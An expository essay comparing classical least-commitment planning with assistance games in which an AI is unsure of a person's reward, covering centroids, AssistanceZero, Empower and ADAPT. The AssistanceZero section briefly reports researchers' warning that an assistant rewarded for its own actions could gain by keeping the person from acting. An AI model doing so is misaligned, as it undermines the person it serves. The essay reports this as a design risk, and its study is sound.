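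Maximising the average reward across the candidates can lead a robot to choose an action that is not the best under any of them. Suppose a person wants either only paperclips or only staples, with even odds. Making only one kind is worth 90 if the robot guesses right and nothing if it guesses wrong, an average of 45. Making 50 of each is worth 50 either way, so the robot does that, though it would specialise if it knew which the person wanted. The compromise is sensible when the robot can learn nothing more, but a robot that could still ask would give up a lot of reward by choosing it. Shah also mentions more cautious rules, such as maximising the worst-case reward, which would favour the mixture here as well.

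A person who expects to leave has a strong reason to be informative first. At $\theta$ = 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to the person and making one of each is worth 1. But a robot that takes the person's choice at face value will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, if the person makes two staples, and 50 of each, worth 50, if the person makes one of each. The person therefore gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterward.

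### When the right reward is not on the list

The dough is reward-robust only with respect to the candidates on the robot's list. If the list contains apple and cherry, but Alice has also stopped eating wheat, the robot will make the wrong dough with complete confidence. Given the earlier figure for replacing a dough, a 5% chance that Alice has stopped eating wheat would make asking first the better plan. But a robot whose list includes only wheat pies assigns that possibility a probability of zero, which its belief update can never raise.

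More observation may therefore not help. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies a robot that follows a person's orders but can deviate when it estimates that another action would be better. If its model of the person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, there is always some chance that it will take a worse action, however long the two work together. He also gives general conditions under which a system that optimises a fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences can cause that person arbitrarily large losses. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) cites the danger of slightly wrong reward functions as a reason to avoid inferring rewards. It proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next.

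A complete list still won't help if the robot misreads the evidence. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, point out that most methods assume people already know their own preferences and act on them with some random error. These methods can fail when people are still learning what they like. If Alice is trying blueberries for the first time, her buying them is weak evidence of which pie she will want tomorrow. People also have biases, which De Peuter and Kaski's assistant tries to learn along with the reward. They found that an assistant that allowed for biases did better than one that didn't, but they also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot always separate biases from the reward. If Alice keeps choosing apple, she may prefer it, or she may never have considered cherry, and a robot that only watches her could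 wait indefinitely without finding out which.

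## How the two kinds of deferral compare

If POP's finished plan leaves two actions unordered, whoever carries it out can pick either order and the plan will still work. The pie filling can't be picked arbitrarily, so a robot that watches Alice indefinitely without learning which pie she wants has a problem that POP never has. The table compares a classical least-commitment planner, such as POP or MOLGEN, with an assistant that is unsure of the reward.

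| | Least-commitment planner | Assistant unsure of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is open | Orders, objects and times that the planner may choose | Choices whose best option depends on the person's wish |
| What holds it open | No constraint forces an option yet | The candidate rewards disagree about the best option |
| What ends the deferral | A newly derived constraint, or a guess | Evidence about the wish, or a delay that costs more than the answer is worth |
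| Cost of waiting | Bookkeeping and sometimes extra search | Lost time, the effort of asking, and opportunities that pass |
| Reversing a mistake | Backtracking, before anyone acts | Sometimes possible, with extra work in the world |
| When stuck | Guess, and keep the alternatives | Ask, compromise, guess or do nothing |

Some of these differences have little to do with rewards. BUMP had exact goals, but its robot still had to unbolt boxes because it acted before the plan was complete. An assistant that only drafts a letter for someone to approve can easily correct a wrong draft, even if it was very unsure what the person wanted. The disadvantages of waiting and the consequences of mistakes therefore depend mostly on whether the system acts while it is still deciding.

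The unknown reward makes a narrower difference, which is that only evidence from the person, direct or indirect, can close the open question.

### True in every completion, optimal under every reward

A necessarily true fact holds in every completion of a plan, much as a reward-robust action is optimal under every candidate reward. Adding an ordering to a plan removes completions, so facts that were necessarily true remain so, and others may become so. Ruling out a candidate reward has the same effect on which actions are reward-robust.

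But a planner may shrink its set of completions at any time. In the three-block problem, "C is clear when its turn comes" held in only one of two completions until POP removed the other by ordering C before B. A robot could make "fill the pie with apples" reward-robust in the same way, by deleting cherry from its list, but this would not change what Alice wants, so only evidence about her can justify the deletion.

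Whether an action is optimal also depends on the alternatives. Even if making dough was the best first step under every wish Alice might have, it may not be once someone brings home a ready-made crust, although her wishes haven't changed. By contrast, whatever was true in every completion of a plan stays true when a new action becomes available, provided the planner doesn't use it.

### Guessing an option and guessing a wish

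MOLGEN's Guess operator resembles an assistant that has finished all the work that is useful whatever the reward is, and then acts on the most likely reward. But when several antibiotics satisfy every constraint, MOLGEN can use any of them, whereas the robot can be wrong about which filling Alice wants even if all the fillings are equally easy to use.

Acting on the most likely reward also ignores how bad the result would be if that guess is wrong. Suppose the robot believes there is a 95% chance that Alice likes walnuts in her pie and a 5% chance that she is allergic to them. A pie with walnuts is worth 10 if she likes them and −100 if she is allergic, while a plain pie is worth 8 either way. Adding walnuts has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than 8, so the robot should leave them out even though she probably wants them.

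Ordinary constraints can't represent this trade-off because they only allow or forbid options. A rule against walnuts would give the right pie here, but it would give the same pie if the risk were one in a million. Dropping the rule would allow walnuts at any level of risk. Whoever writes the constraint has to weigh the possible losses beforehand, and the planner has no record of that reasoning.

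*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* measures the loss directly as assistance regret, which is how much less total reward the person and assistant earn than they would have earned with the best pair of policies chosen in hindsight. An allergic reaction adds far more to the regret than a slightly late pie does, whereas a planner with a deadline and an allergy rule would treat both simply as failures.

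### The controllability tests applied to rewards

The three controllability tests for schedules have counterparts in planning with an unknown reward. Strong controllability resembles having one fixed policy that suits every reward. Weak controllability resembles having a good policy for each reward, provided the assistant knows the reward before it plans. Dynamic controllability resembles acting while learning the reward.

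The central condition of dynamic controllability is that a scheduler must make the same decisions in two situations until its observations of them differ. The same condition applies to the robot. If Alice would have behaved identically so far whether she wanted apple or cherry, the robot must act identically in both cases. It therefore cannot carry out a plan that requires using the right filling in each case before the evidence differs.

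The pass-or-fail form of the tests is less useful for rewards. In a problem like the pie, each reward has some best policy, so every case passes the weak test. The strong test fails as soon as two rewards call for different fillings. Expected values are more informative:

$$V_{\text{fixed}} \le V_{\text{learning}} \le V_{\text{known}}$$

The left side is the value of the best policy that ignores new evidence, the middle is the value when the robot can respond to evidence, and the right side is the value when it is given the answer at the start without having to ask. In the earlier example with two fruits and a question that reduces the reward by 1, the three values are 5.4, 7.2 and 0.9 × 10 = 9. Not knowing the wish lowers the value by 3.6, and asking after making the dough recovers half of that. Two-phase reward learning gives 7.1, less than the known-reward case, because the robot must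 first give up some reward to get the answer.

The two kinds of deferral also differ in when information arrives. A dynamic schedule relies on the fact that the baker's dough always finishes rising within four hours, but there may be no limit on how long Alice takes to answer. But a person can reveal some things earlier than a physical process can. The baker could not time the oven because the dough gave no early sign of when it would be ready, while a colleague who knew when she would finish could say so at the start.

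### Classical planners with several possible goals

A body of work between the two fields keeps classical planning's explicit goals but gives the planner several, only one of which will matter. Part of the motivation is that, as Freedman and Zilberstein point out in *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, a program may recognise someone's goal too late to compute a useful response.

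*Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) describes an assistant that starts with what the likely goals have in common. In the demonstration, a user and the assistant take turns moving lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom. The assistant estimates the probability of each word by comparing the user's moves with optimal plans. It then looks for "necessities", which are facts shared by goals whose combined probability reaches a threshold, and plans to make them true.

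Suppose "mother" and "father" each have a probability of 0.4, and the other possible words have nothing in common with them. With a threshold of 0.7, the program starts building the shared ending, "ther". With a threshold of 0.9, it finds no necessities and does nothing. With a threshold of 0.3, it looks for a plan that puts both O and A directly on top of T, which is impossible, so it does nothing.

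Even when every candidate goal requires the same condition, achieving that condition next may not be a reward-robust action. "Cat" and "car" both require C on A, but if the program puts C on A first, someone has to take C off again before A can go on T or R. The Sussman anomaly involves the same kind of problem. The assistant therefore has to compare whole plans as well as goals.

When the program had no plan, it passed its turn, and some demonstrations failed because it was still holding a block the user needed. POP can stop without finding a plan and not get in anyone's way, but an assistant that stops halfway may leave the person worse off than if it had never helped. Freedman and colleagues suggest a default goal of holding nothing, which would at least let the user finish alone.

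The demonstration also showed how an assistant can distort its own evidence. The program treated its own moves as observations, so its mistakes skewed its later estimates of the user's goal. Some users treated the game as a puzzle and chose moves that would make their goal easy to infer. Giving the user a head start made the early moves less ambiguous, but users found the help less useful if the head start was too long. A bolt could not have caused any of these problems, though the evidence for them comes from informal observations of about fifteen people at a conference.

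An assistant can also influence a person who is still learning what she likes, which is the case Chan and colleagues study. If the robot bakes cherry pies because Alice once chose cherry, it limits which other pies she gets to try. Her later choices may then seem to confirm a preference that the robot helped create.

### Measuring help

Freedman, Levine and colleagues, in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose a way to measure what an assistant's choices are worth. They define helpfulness as the cost of the task for the person alone minus its cost for the team:

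$$H = \text{cost}(\text{person alone}) - \text{cost}(\text{team})$$

In one simulated kitchen, a person needs ten steps to assemble a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot, so the robot's helpfulness is 4 steps saved, or 40%. In one run, the robot only watched for the first two steps, until it had identified the pie, and the team still finished in six. Deferral added no steps because the two could share the remaining work well enough to make up for the late start. Whether this is possible depends on the task and can't be determined from a least-commitment rule alone.

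If the goal is uncertain, the robot can average over the possible team plans $\pi$, given its observations $O$:

$$E[H_R \mid O] = \sum_{\pi} H_R(\pi)\,P(\pi \mid O)$$

Here $H_R$ is helpfulness as a share of the person's cost alone. Freedman and colleagues ran 2,100 simulations of a breakfast that was equally likely to be oatmeal, cereal or waffles. The robot could start at once or watch first, and they varied the maximum probability of failure its controller would accept. When the controller accepted a higher probability of failure, the robot gave more help on average but failed more often, for example by starting the wrong breakfast.

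The simulations probably overstate how helpful the bold robot is, because they stopped at a failure and counted helpfulness only up to that point, leaving out the work of recovering. Even so, "wait until certain" is an incomplete rule for an assistant, because the safest action in the simulations was often to do nothing, which left the person to do nearly all the work.

### A good place to wait

The shared-goal approach helps little when the goals have nothing in common. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States in Planning*, instead look for a state from which every goal is reasonably close. One of their examples is a forest ranger who must choose a campsite before knowing where a fire will start.

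For a set of possible goals $\mathcal{G}$, let $h^*(s,G)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan from state $s$ to goal $G$. A centroid is a reachable state that minimises the average cost, and a minimum covering state minimises the largest:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} h^*(s,G) \qquad\qquad \max_{G \in \mathcal{G}} h^*(s,G)$$

For an assistant that is uncertain about the reward, minimising the average cost is like maximising expected reward when the candidate rewards are equally likely, and minimising the largest cost is like protecting against the worst case.

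The exact algorithm visits every reachable state and computes an optimal plan from there to each goal. Pozanco and colleagues tested it on 20 random maps of 20 by 20 squares, each with four possible fires. Waiting at a centroid reduced the average cost of reaching a fire to 8.0, about 42% less than from the starting point, and the largest cost was 11.8. Waiting at a minimum covering state raised the average to 8.5 but lowered the largest cost to 10.6. The search took almost nine minutes per map. When it used estimated costs instead of optimal plans, it took 0.2 seconds and found equally good states, because the estimates happened to be exact on these maps.

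The estimates were less accurate in the block-spelling game, where the average cost from the chosen state was 8.1 with estimates and 6.5 with the exact method. One of the exact centroids already spelled one of the possible words, because finishing a word can reduce the average cost. So a centroid is a good place to respond from, but it doesn't necessarily avoid commitment.

Moving to a centroid may not be optimal for any single goal. Suppose a robot can reach each of three rooms by a separate five-step corridor, or walk four steps to a landing that is two steps from every room. If it knew the right room, it would take the corridor and arrive in five steps instead of six. But if it will learn the right room only after four steps, it does best to go to the landing, and it arrives after six steps in total. It would need nine if it waited at the start, and about 7.7 on average if it started down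 a random corridor.

The advantage of the landing depends on when the answer comes, which the definition of a centroid leaves out. Pozanco and colleagues also don't count the actions needed to reach the centroid. An assistant's calculation would have to include both, along with unequal probabilities, which they say would be straightforward to add.

*A Compilation Based Approach to Finding Centroids and Minimum Covering States* (Karpas, 2022) turns the search into a single classical planning problem with one copy of the world for each goal. At first, every action applies to all the copies at once and has zero cost. The planner can then split the copies and work towards each goal separately, at the normal action costs. The lowest-cost solution splits at a centroid. This method solved all 90 test problems, while exhaustive search solved 54, and it was more than 100 times faster on the problems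 that both solved. For minimum covering states, it solved all 50 standard planning problems but only one of 40 grid maps, where exhaustive search solved 33. *Computing Planning Centroids and Minimum Covering States Using Symbolic Bidirectional Search* (Pozanco, Torralba and Borrajo, 2024) introduced methods that scale much better than both the compilation and exhaustive search.

Almost the same construction, with different costs, measures how long someone can act optimally before an observer can tell which goal they are pursuing. This comes closer to reward-robust action. If the optimal plans for two possible goals begin with the same five actions, an assistant can take all five without knowing which goal is right. In Karpas's grid example, the longest shared route and the centroid are in different places, so doing what every plan needs can conflict with going where every goal is close.

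All these methods need a list of goals, and the exact version of Pozanco and colleagues' algorithm ran out of time with more than 16 goals. *AvE* (2020) avoids the list by having the assistant increase the person's ability to control their environment. This is an exception to the claim that an assistant must find out the reward, because clearing a blocked doorway can help someone whatever they plan to do next. However, this approach doesn't help with choosing a pie filling, which somebody still has to do.

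### Least commitment with a person in the plan

*Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) describes Pike, a program that controls a robot working alongside a person. Pike is the clearest case of least-commitment methods being used in research on assistance. Levine and Williams call its approach least-commitment, build its schedules on simple temporal networks, and extend the causal links of partial-order planning with labels that record which choices each link depends on.

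In their breakfast example, someone late for work has seven minutes for coffee or juice and a bagel or cereal. If she picks up a mug, Pike infers that she wants coffee, because juice would need a glass, and the robot fetches the coffee grounds. Coffee and a toasted bagel together would take too long, so Pike also infers that she will have cereal, and the robot gets the milk. Constraint propagation narrows the person's choices and the robot's at the same time. These inferences work only if she acts rationally and the plan contains everything she might want.

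Levine and Williams compared Pike with a program that guessed all the person's choices in advance and replanned after a wrong guess. On 2,000 generated problems, Pike completed the task 13.4% faster on average. If recovering from a wrong action had taken no time, the advantage would have been 2.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding wrong actions during execution, whereas POP never postponed an ordering for that reason. The problems suited Pike, because the person always chose before the robot had to respond, and each choice had exactly one correct response.

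Pike also uses a standard from planning that can be wrong for an assistant. It lets the robot make any choice that leaves at least one correct way to finish the plan, and Levine and Williams acknowledge that this can limit the person's later choices. If the robot fetches the juice, the person can no longer make coffee, but the plan can still succeed. That standard is enough for a planner choosing between two orders of chores, but it may leave someone who wanted coffee with the wrong breakfast. An assistant that served her wishes would have to wait for her to choose the mug or glass before fetching either drink, unless it had good evidence about which drink she wanted.

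Keeping more choices open also took more computation. Pike prepares for the possible choices before execution starts, and on 124 of 500 randomly generated plans this preparation exceeded a 30-minute limit. Levine and Williams recommend including the choices a person is likely to make and leaving out very unlikely ones. That makes the plan manageable but brings back the risk that the person wants something the robot has not considered.

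### Was least-commitment planning a precursor?

An earlier idea can be called a precursor because later researchers built on it, or only because it looks similar. Least-commitment planning is a precursor of Pike in the first sense, since Levine and Williams name the planners and temporal networks they build on. The planners for several possible goals inherit STRIPS-style actions and goals, but centroids and necessities don't depend on partial-order plans.

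The evidence for influence on assistance games is much weaker. *AssistanceZero* credits the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, and Shah and colleagues in 2020. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, and solved their game as a POMDP. The idea can therefore be traced through decision theory and learning, without NOAH or MOLGEN. Partial-order planning was standard textbook material for many years, so it could have had an indirect influence without being credited, but the similarity alone is poor evidence of that.

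If the reason for waiting matters more than what the plan looks like, the closest early parallel to the deferral by Alice's robot is in economics. Arrow and Fisher published their argument for delaying irreversible development in 1974, a year before Sacerdoti described NOAH. Their decision-maker, like the robot, waits for outside information that could change an irreversible choice, whereas NOAH already had all the information it needed to schedule painting the ceiling before painting the ladder.

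## What carries over to learned agents

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Gemini, gets its behaviour from training and has no list of open decisions like the one in a partial-order plan. When a model leaves a choice open, the only outward sign is a question, a general answer or work on something else first.

Language models tend to commit early unless designers help them postpone the right choices. Designers can give a learned agent an explicit belief about the person's goal and a search that uses that belief. They can also train the agent to leave some choices to the person, or keep the record of open decisions in a separate program.

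### Early answers that stick

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 of them melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user starts by asking only how long Jay will take to be ready. A model that answers using only the rate and the target will give three hours. The right answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's net gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

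Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived whole. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. On the maths and coding tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may have differed from those they answered late.

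POP also guesses, but it can backtrack to its state before a bad guess. In an ordinary conversation, a model's wrong answer stays in the text it reads before writing the next. Laban and colleagues found that even the correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those from complete instructions, which would fit models patching old answers. Restating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 with complete instructions.

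An early answer is not always a mistake, though. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users were unusually passive and didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real person who read "three hours" might reply at once that the snowballs melt, and the early answer would then have drawn out the missing detail, as a question would.

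When Laban's team repeated the test on later models, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that frontier models still do worse when a user clarifies, rejects or revises a request than on matched single-turn versions. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one of them kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

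In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of this decline may come from the grading, because the automatic judge had no access to the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, looked more directly at what remains of an early assumption after the user corrects it. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for tomorrow's "review", and the model assumes this means a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed, the model adds the causes but keeps the tone of a board presentation.

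In experiments by Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Both models were more than a year old by then, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as strong in coding as in writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in a program gets built into its interfaces and data formats, whereas a writer can often fix a wrong assumption locally.

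### Looking for commitments inside the model

A designer might try to tell from a network's internal activity which decisions are still open. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a Llama model with search tools answer each of 100 questions ten times. For each question, they measured how similar the model's internal states were across the ten runs at the fourth step. The runs tended to vary less in length on questions where the states were more similar (correlation −0.35).

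This shows that the agent has settled into a pattern, but not which decision it has made or whether it decided too early. Much of the correlation arose because runs that found the same documents had similar states and behaved similarly. The correlation also vanished on hard questions, and the internal states looked about as similar when the agent was confidently wrong as when it was reliably right. In contrast, a partial-order plan records the exact ordering that the planner has added and the link that made it necessary.

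*How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that, in many cases, signals from the early part of a model's written reasoning predicted failure better than signals from the whole of it. This pattern is consistent with early commitment to a wrong path. It was the most common kind of failure in the study and appeared in five model families.

A required answer format can add to the pressure to commit early. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) repeatedly asked one model the same question about whether to walk or drive, and 95% of its definite answers were wrong. When the instructions required a fixed format with an early slot for the action, every sampled answer was wrong. FLECS had a similar problem when it had to name a brush too early. The 2026 study used only one question and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often formats cause the problem.

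### Search with a belief about the goal

AssistanceZero, a system by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, includes an explicit prediction of what the person wants. It learns to play an assistance game in which a person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, counting air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, and their shared reward is the progress made at each step:

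$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of blocks the players must place or break to finish the house $\theta$, and $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step. A correct action earns one point and an incorrect one loses a point.

*AssistanceZero* first describes an assistant trained with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Early in training, the assistant mainly learned that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so it built almost nothing. It rarely acted prematurely, but it didn't help the person either. Rewarding it only for its own actions and adding other training aids raised the share of the house it built to 7%. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous because the assistant could gain by keeping the person from acting.

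AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its network reads the history $h$ of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives, for each location, a probability for each block type.
- The person head predicts the person's next action.

The system then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and gradually concentrates on promising ones. At each point in a simulation, it picks the assistant's action $a$ with the highest value of

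$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

$Q$ is the action's average result in the simulations so far, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability for it, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search then samples a reply from the person head and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals that the goal head outputs.

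Because this reward is a sum over blocks, the program doesn't have to enumerate the roughly $10^{400}$ possible houses. If the goal head gives a 70% chance that an empty location should be stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The search can also find that waiting is better, because each simulated action by the person leads to a new history and a new prediction of the goal. The averaging rule for shared autonomy could not evaluate waiting this way.

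The assistant also needs realistic simulated people to train with. Simulated people trained purely to maximise reward had built about 80% of a house after three minutes, while real people had built 25%. Assistants trained with these unrealistically efficient partners did worst. The best partners combined imitation of recorded players with search.

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble common AI products. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games and acted only when it was confident, much like a code-completion tool. The other had further training to imitate an expert human assistant, which is also how developers begin to turn language models into assistants. The table in *AssistanceZero* gives these averages for games with a simulated person:

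| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The gap is large, but the imitating assistant learned from only a few recorded games with the expert. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage in which language models learn from people's ratings of their answers.

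In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built walls one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

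These results don't show that AssistanceZero does shared work first, because they measure how much it built but not in what order. The researchers note that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the goal, which makes it the closest thing in the game to Alice's pie crust. But in their example, the assistant began to dig only after the person had outlined the foundation. It may have been waiting until the likely houses all required digging in the same place, or it may have learned that an outline usually comes before digging.

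Mistakes in this game are also easy to undo. A wrong block loses a point, but whoever breaks it gets the point back, so the main loss is time. An assistant that learned when to wait under these conditions might wait too little in a kitchen, where some actions, such as baking apples into a pie, can't be undone.

### Shah's doubt about assistance games

Rohin Shah, who argued for assistance over two-phase reward learning, considers assistance games a good framework but doubts that they will solve the problem if general AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. In his view, training is then a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program it finds. To provide the benefits of assistance, that program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and narrow this uncertainty by watching them. But training constrains only the program's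 behavior on the training inputs, where many programs behave the same way and only some of them reason like an assistant. Shah would be more interested in assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

AssistanceZero is a partial answer, because it combines deep learning with a belief and a search that its designers specified. Memory of the game was also essential, since a version without it made no net contribution to the house, while the full version built about a quarter of it. This fits the idea that the assistant works by gathering evidence about the goal.

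But AssistanceZero did just as well when search was switched off after training and the policy head chose every action. Training with search had shaped the network enough that it could perform as well without it. Running the assistant this way takes less compute, but it also raises Shah's doubt again, because the policy head is learned and nothing guarantees that it follows the goal head's prediction. The goal head is learned too, and the tests used new houses from the same collection as the training houses.

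The paper also outlines how to use assistance games to train language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a large collection of task descriptions would supply the possible goals. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking questions whenever the task was too complex to describe in a message or two. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, so the assistant would gain from finding bugs the user misses.

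This remains a proposal. Training methods that reward one response at a time give a model little reason to ask a question now so that it can do better later, and the proposal would remove that flaw. It would not determine which program the training finds, and the outline contains no goal head that someone could inspect.

### Training a model to stop

An assistant can leave a choice to a person without knowing what they want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a code-completion assistant called Empower to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They build on the idea of increasing a person's influence over what happens next.

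To prepare the training data, they take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and have a language model estimate how likely each possible continuation was. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch $i$ that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta$$

A token is a word or part of a word, $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta$ at 0.32, the whole stretch of tokens must have a probability above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so the training example ends after the third token.

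The estimating model is given only the program so far, not the problem it is meant to solve. Code to which the model assigns high probability is therefore likely to be useful for many purposes, much as the crust suits every pie. But such code is not necessarily reward-robust. If 85% of people wanted apple pie, an 80% threshold would let the assistant add the apples. The threshold also does not account for how much harm a wrong continuation would do. The assistant may also stop at choices that hardly matter, because a variable's name can be hard to predict even though it makes no difference to what the program does.

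In tests with a simulated programmer on 554 problems, the success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with an assistant trained to write continuations of a fixed length. Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
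| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would rather use Empower, perhaps partly because they prefer short suggestions. The simulated tests give some reason to think that stopping in the right place matters too, since an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens had a similar acceptance rate with two of the models but led to fewer correct programs. People also preferred much less caution than the simulated tests had used. For the human study, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 4 after a pilot, allowing any stretch with a probability above about 6%.

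Empower works because the programmer is at the keyboard and makes the next decision anyway. A robot that stopped at the choice of filling while Alice was at the office would make no progress until she came home, and it would have no reason to ask her anything.

### Training a model to ask

In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to ask users about their preferences. Their benchmark places an agent in a simulated kitchen described in text, with tasks such as making cereal and coffee. It has 16 simulated users with an average of about 14 preferences each, such as non-dairy milk or nuts on sweet breakfasts. About five or six of these apply to a given task, and the agent knows none of them at the start.

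Their training method, Reflection-DPO, uses a teacher and a student that start from the same language model. The teacher knows the user's preferences and the student doesn't. After the student has attempted a task, the teacher proposes what it would have done at each step. If the teacher would have added almonds to the cereal, the student has to suggest a question that might have led it to the same action, such as which toppings the user likes. The method then calculates

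$$\Delta_q = P(a^t \mid q, x) - P(a^t \mid x)$$

where $a^t$ is the teacher's action, $q$ is the question, $x$ is the history so far, and $P$ is the probability that the student would choose that action. If the question raises this probability enough, asking it becomes the preferred action in the training data. If the student already favours the teacher's action, or the question doesn't help and the action isn't too unlikely for the student, the teacher's action becomes the preferred one.

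The table gives the share of applicable preferences that each agent satisfied for users who were not in the training data.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |
| Reflection-DPO without the questions | 16.5% | 0.9 |

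The last row shows a risk of training an assistant by imitation. A student that learned only from the teacher's actions did worse than an agent that never asked. The teacher knows the preferences and doesn't need to ask, so a student that copies it learns to act as if it knew them too. Such a policy would fail the test of dynamic controllability because it depends on preferences that the student hasn't observed.

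The timing of Reflection-DPO's questions looks a little like good deferral. The trained agent tended to explore the kitchen before asking questions, and it asked about details only when they became relevant. For example, once it had learned that a user wanted nuts on cereal, it asked which kind. Finding out what is in the cupboards helps with any breakfast and can make some questions unnecessary. But this description is Patel and colleagues' subjective reading of the runs, and they attribute the agent's slow start to its early exploration. Training did not penalize questions, so the agent had no reason to wait and see whether one would become unnecessary. The researchers acknowledge that it asks more than it needs to.

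### Keeping the record outside the model

A separate program could keep the list that the model lacks. Lin and colleagues propose that assistants track whether each assumption is tentative, confirmed, unresolved or invalidated. They warn that an ordinary summary can lose this information by turning two possible interpretations into one settled fact. A record that can hold only one interpretation has the same problem.

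Partial-order planning suggests adding links from each assumption to the steps that rely on it. Suppose a user asks for a chart of monthly sales and doesn't mention whether the figures should include tax. A language model could propose the steps and the program could store what each one needs:

| Step | Needs | Depends on the tax question |
|---|---|---|
| Load the sales records | – | no |
| Remove duplicates | loaded records | no |
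| Add up each month's sales | clean records | yes |
| Draw the chart | monthly totals | yes, through the totals |
| Write the function that saves the chart | – | no |

The program can send the question to the user and start on the three independent steps while it waits. If the model has already wrongly guessed that the user wants tax included, the program can use the links to redo only the totals and the chart. It can also delete the old versions from the model's next input so that they can't influence the new ones.

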